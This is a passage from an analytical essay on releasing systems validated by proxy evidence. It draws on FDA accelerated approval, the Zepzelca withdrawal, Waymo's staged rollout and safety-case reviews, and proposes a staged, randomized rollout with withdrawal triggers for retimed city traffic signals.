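Insurers face a similar problem when they decide how far to rely on one city's crashes. Jang fitted a model to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. Each city's own record received a weight of 0.12 to 0.46, and the rest of the estimate came from the pooled data. If a city's real crashes get this little weight, a developer needs a very good argument for giving simulated crashes full weight.

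Proxy evidence can enter the calculation in the same way, with a weight based on how well the proxy predicted the effects of past interventions. But the model treats each source as independent. If a near-miss estimate and a crash estimate come from the same simulated drivers, an error in those drivers affects both, and adding the estimates counts the same evidence twice.

The decision also depends on how much harm a release could do before anyone noticed, so the same evidence could justify a small release and rule out a large one. With a weight of one tenth, the rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2, more than twice the human rate. That would mean about 0.24 extra fatal crashes over 20 million miles and about 120 over 10 billion miles.

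### Drugs approved on a proxy

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs before their benefit has been verified, through a programme called accelerated approval. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a drug for a serious condition can qualify if it affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. After approval, the company must run a trial to verify the benefit, and the label must describe the remaining uncertainty.

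For a long time the FDA had little power to make companies finish. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite a 2022 government report on 104 of these drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials, 35 of which were past their original completion dates. Congress was also concerned about the approval of aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that cleared plaque, which led three of the FDA's advisers to resign. In December 2022 it changed the law:

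- The FDA must set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the date of approval, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- It may require the trial to be under way before approval.
- Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence shows the drug isn't safe or effective, or the company promotes it misleadingly.

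FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), also a draft, says that to count as underway, a trial needs a realistic completion date, enough progress to make that date believable, and some enrolled patients. If the FDA expects recruitment to be especially hard once the drug is on sale, it may require full enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future outbreak.

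### How often the benefit was confirmed

Most of the evidence on the programme's record comes from cancer drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. For the 102 converted approvals, 34 confirmatory trials showed longer survival. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

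The FDA's decision to convert an accelerated approval to a regular one is therefore weaker evidence of clinical benefit than it sounds. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) summarises a study of 46 cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 63% had regular approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. The study also covered 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 40% of them on overall survival, 44% on progression-free survival and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage, so it was often checking one proxy against another.

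A drug without proven survival benefit may still help, since trials can be too small or too short to detect an effect. But the programme's benefits were very uneven. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that early access gave about 179,000 older Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, a total of about 76,000 extra years of life, 68% of which came from three approvals. About 45% of the patients received drugs that extend survival, and 17% received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion.

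Almost none of these drugs produced a gain close to the average of five months per patient. The programme's overall benefit depends on a few large successes, so it is weak evidence about whether a particular approval was wise. A city that released many optimizers could accept some failures for the same reason, provided it could identify and withdraw them.

### Zepzelca, from approval to withdrawal

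In June 2020 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. The evidence came from an open-label study of 105 patients with no comparison group. Tumours shrank in 37 of them (35%), according to AJMC's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Lurbinectedin in Metastatic Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2020).

The first confirmatory trial, Atlantis, combined Zepzelca with another drug and found no improvement in survival over standard chemotherapy. Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug* reports that the FDA rejected a petition in 2022 to withdraw the approval. The agency noted that Atlantis had used less than the approved dose and that patients still had few alternatives. Both points were reasonable, but the lower dose meant that the trial could not show whether the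 drug worked as approved.

A second trial, LAGOON, recruited 724 people at more than 200 sites and included a group on the approved dose. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, announced the results in June 2026.

| | Zepzelca alone | Lower-dose Zepzelca with irinotecan | Standard chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 240 | 242 | 242 |
| Median survival | 8.7 months | 10.9 months | 10.7 months |
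| Risk of death relative to chemotherapy (95% interval) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) | 0.90 (0.73–1.12) | – |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 35% | 63% | 64% |

The interval for Zepzelca alone is consistent with no difference, so the trial did not prove that the drug shortened lives. But Jazz had to show a benefit, and the trial found none. In August, Jazz said it would ask the FDA to remove this use from the label, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The withdrawal came more than six years after the approval but less than four months after the results.

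Jazz pointed out that LAGOON's chemotherapy group did better than such patients had in the past, which shows the danger of approving a drug or an optimizer without a benchmark from the same period. LAGOON also covered a broader population than the original study, including people whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord. Among those people, the risk of death was 79% higher with Zepzelca alone. Subgroup results are often unreliable, but this kind of harm can appear when a system is used beyond the conditions of its first test.

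The drug remains on sale for another use. In a separate trial, it reduced the risk of death by 27% when combined with an immunotherapy as maintenance treatment after initial chemotherapy. A withdrawal should therefore specify the version and the conditions it covers.

### Why confirmation took so long

Confirmation took much longer when companies started the confirmatory trial late. In Tibau and colleagues' data, the median time to regular approval was 2.8 years if the trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Better-organised companies with more promising drugs may start trials earlier, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

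Selling the drug can slow the trial, because patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to join a study that might assign them to something else. Treatments also change in the meantime. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* reports that the maker of Zydelig withdrew two uses of the drug because changes in treatment had made it hard to recruit patients. The maker of Zepzelca lost years to a trial of a different dose and combination.

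The same problem affects other studies that the FDA orders after approval. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, through its ordinary route, but required a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that only 21 had enrolled by autumn 2025. By then the FDA was linking the drug to dozens of cases of liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

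A company with a weak product also has little to gain from finishing its confirmatory trial, because a failed trial can end its sales. Tibau and colleagues found that accelerated approvals took a median of 2.2 years to convert to regular approval when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not. They suggest that patients and doctors treat a late trial as a warning sign. Part of the gap is probably statistical, since larger effects need fewer events to detect. On FDA's *Withdrawn* list of cancer approvals, the time from approval to withdrawal ranges from 16 months to more than 12 years.

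### Staged release and safety cases

A driverless-car company can limit exposure much more tightly than a drug regulator can. Waymo first drives new vehicle models with a specialist on board. In new cities, it then carries only employees, with no specialist on board, before it accepts public riders. In Dallas and Houston, it opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. It adds freeways later, after separate driverless tests. At each stage, the company can stop before it puts a larger group at risk.

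Waymo also puts its system through a formal safety review before deployment and has published its acceptance criteria. Publishing criteria in advance makes it harder for the company to lower the standard for a release it badly wants. But Waymo applies the criteria itself, so outsiders have to trust its judgement of whether a particular release passed.

A safety case organises the evidence for such a review. It starts with a claim, such as "this system will cause fewer deaths than human drivers on these streets", and breaks it into smaller claims that each need support. In the earlier example, one smaller claim would be that the simulator predicts real crash rates to within 22%. A reviewer who doubts this can ask for past comparisons of predicted and real crash rates, and can see that the case for release fails without them.

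Preparing a safety case can also become a search for reasons to approve. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was already safe. A reviewer's job should therefore be to find flaws in the argument, and the reviewer should not depend on the developer's approval.

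Regulators differ in what they require before driverless vehicles are released. American federal law has no approval step for driverless software. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet equipment standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. California also requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the government does not plan to have the full system working until late 2027.

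The European Union requires approval before release. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance level. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours on the road without a death to show that its vehicles meet this level. In practice, it has to rely on simulation, track tests and an audit of how it manages safety.

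### The dispute over waiting

Waiting for better evidence also leads to avoidable deaths if the system works. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), David Groves and Nidhi Kalra, a co-author of *Driving to Safety*, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of assumptions, the early release nearly always saved more lives, and in some scenarios hundreds of thousands more.

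A simplified version shows why. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars take over another 5% of all driving each year after their release. They start 10% safer than people and improve by 10 percentage points a year, up to 90%. Releasing them now prevents about 75,000 deaths over ten years. Waiting until they are 90% safer, in year nine, prevents about 5,400, even if they improve just as quickly without public use. Early release prevents only about 1,000 deaths in the first two years, when the cars are barely safer than people. Most of the benefit comes later, because many cars are already on the road by the time they are much safer.

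Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and author of *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), questions whether anyone would know that the cars were 10% safer. By the formula given earlier, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 600 expected deaths, or 55 billion miles of driving. Suppose the cars are 50% more dangerous, and it takes three years to find out. They would cause about 6,000 extra deaths. If the public then refused to accept driverless cars until year nine, the ten-year result would be about 600 more deaths instead of 75,000 fewer.

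Such a loss of trust is realistic. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Koopman also objects to judging safety by average risk. Suppose cars in a city kill 80 occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a new system changes those numbers to 50 and 30. Total deaths fall by 20%, but pedestrians, who did not choose the system and gain nothing from it, face 50% more risk. The human average also includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a machine could beat that average while making mistakes that would count as negligence in a person.

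Supporters of early release can reply that rejecting the system would mean accepting 20 additional deaths to avoid changing who dies, and that people who die while a regulator waits get little public attention. Neither reply removes the need to report risk for each group, and doing so takes little effort.

Waymo's results show that this conflict doesn't always arise. By its own figures through June 2026, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. But Waymo expanded in stages and was far more than 10% safer by the time it had a large fleet, so its record supports starting early with few vehicles rather than releasing barely safer cars in large numbers. Starting small lets developers gather road evidence without risking thousands of lives on an unverified estimate. Koopman's objections are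 strongest when a company wants to expand before its evidence justifies it.

### A release plan for the traffic signals

The city has chosen the signal-timing plan that scored best in a search of 100. The plan should reduce injury crashes by about 10%. Before releasing it, the city puts its road corridors in random order. The first half will get the new timings in stages, and the second half will keep the old ones as a control group. This comparison plays the same role as a confirmatory trial that is already under way at approval.

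| Stage | Junctions with new timings | Length | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 months | Held-out proxies stay within their limits |
| 2 | 40 | 6 months | Injury crashes are consistent with the number the proxies predict |
| 3 | 100 | 2 years | The city can rule out a 10% rise in injury crashes |
| 4 | 160 | Several years | No withdrawal trigger occurs |

The first stage limits the damage from an obvious mistake. Ten junctions have about 5 injury crashes in three months, so software that doubled the risk would cause only about 5 more. They also have about 150 crossing conflicts in that time. If the city stops when conflicts rise by more than 15%, it has about a 95% chance of catching a plan that raises them by 30%, and about a 3% chance of stopping a harmless one.

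The third stage is the confirmatory test. At the old rate, each half of the city would have about 400 injury crashes over two years. To rule out a 10% rise with 95% confidence, the retimed half must have at least about 2% fewer crashes than the control half. A plan that prevents 10% of injury crashes has an 87% chance of passing, a plan with no effect has a 38% chance, and one that raises them by 10% has a 5% chance. Showing a 10% reduction in injuries would take about six years. The city accepts the weaker test because the software also cuts delay, but it should not advertise a pass as proof of fewer injuries.

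If the software works as hoped, keeping 100 junctions on the old timings as a control group means about 20 injury crashes a year that it could have prevented. If the software is as harmful as the plan in the earlier example, keeping the old timings avoids about the same number. The city doesn't yet know which is true, so it is reasonable to accept the risk of those extra crashes to find out.

The city restores the old timings if any of these things happens:

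- **Proxies:** crossing conflicts, or pedestrians crossing on red, average more than 15% above the level expected from the control junctions over any three months.
- **Injury crashes:** a running ratio designed to detect a 25% rise reaches 40. With 100 junctions, a rise of that size would take about eight months to trigger it, on average.
- **Fatal crashes:** the 100 retimed junctions have 7 in the first year or 9 within two years, when the old rate predicts 1 a year. This also corresponds to a ratio of 40, so the two crash alarms together have at most a 5% chance of being false.
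- **Time:** three years after the first junction changes, the city still hasn't confirmed the result. The first three stages take 33 months, which leaves three for late police records.

Under the last trigger, the permission expires, so the supplier has a reason to help finish the trial. In drug approval, by contrast, an unconfirmed drug usually stays on sale until somebody removes it. Someone outside the traffic department should apply the triggers, because that department will be under pressure to keep the shorter queues.

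Even after confirmation, 40 randomly chosen junctions keep the old timings, in case drivers slowly adapt to the new ones in dangerous ways. A software update that changes the timings starts again at 10 junctions, and the city publishes the update's results separately from those of the version it replaces.
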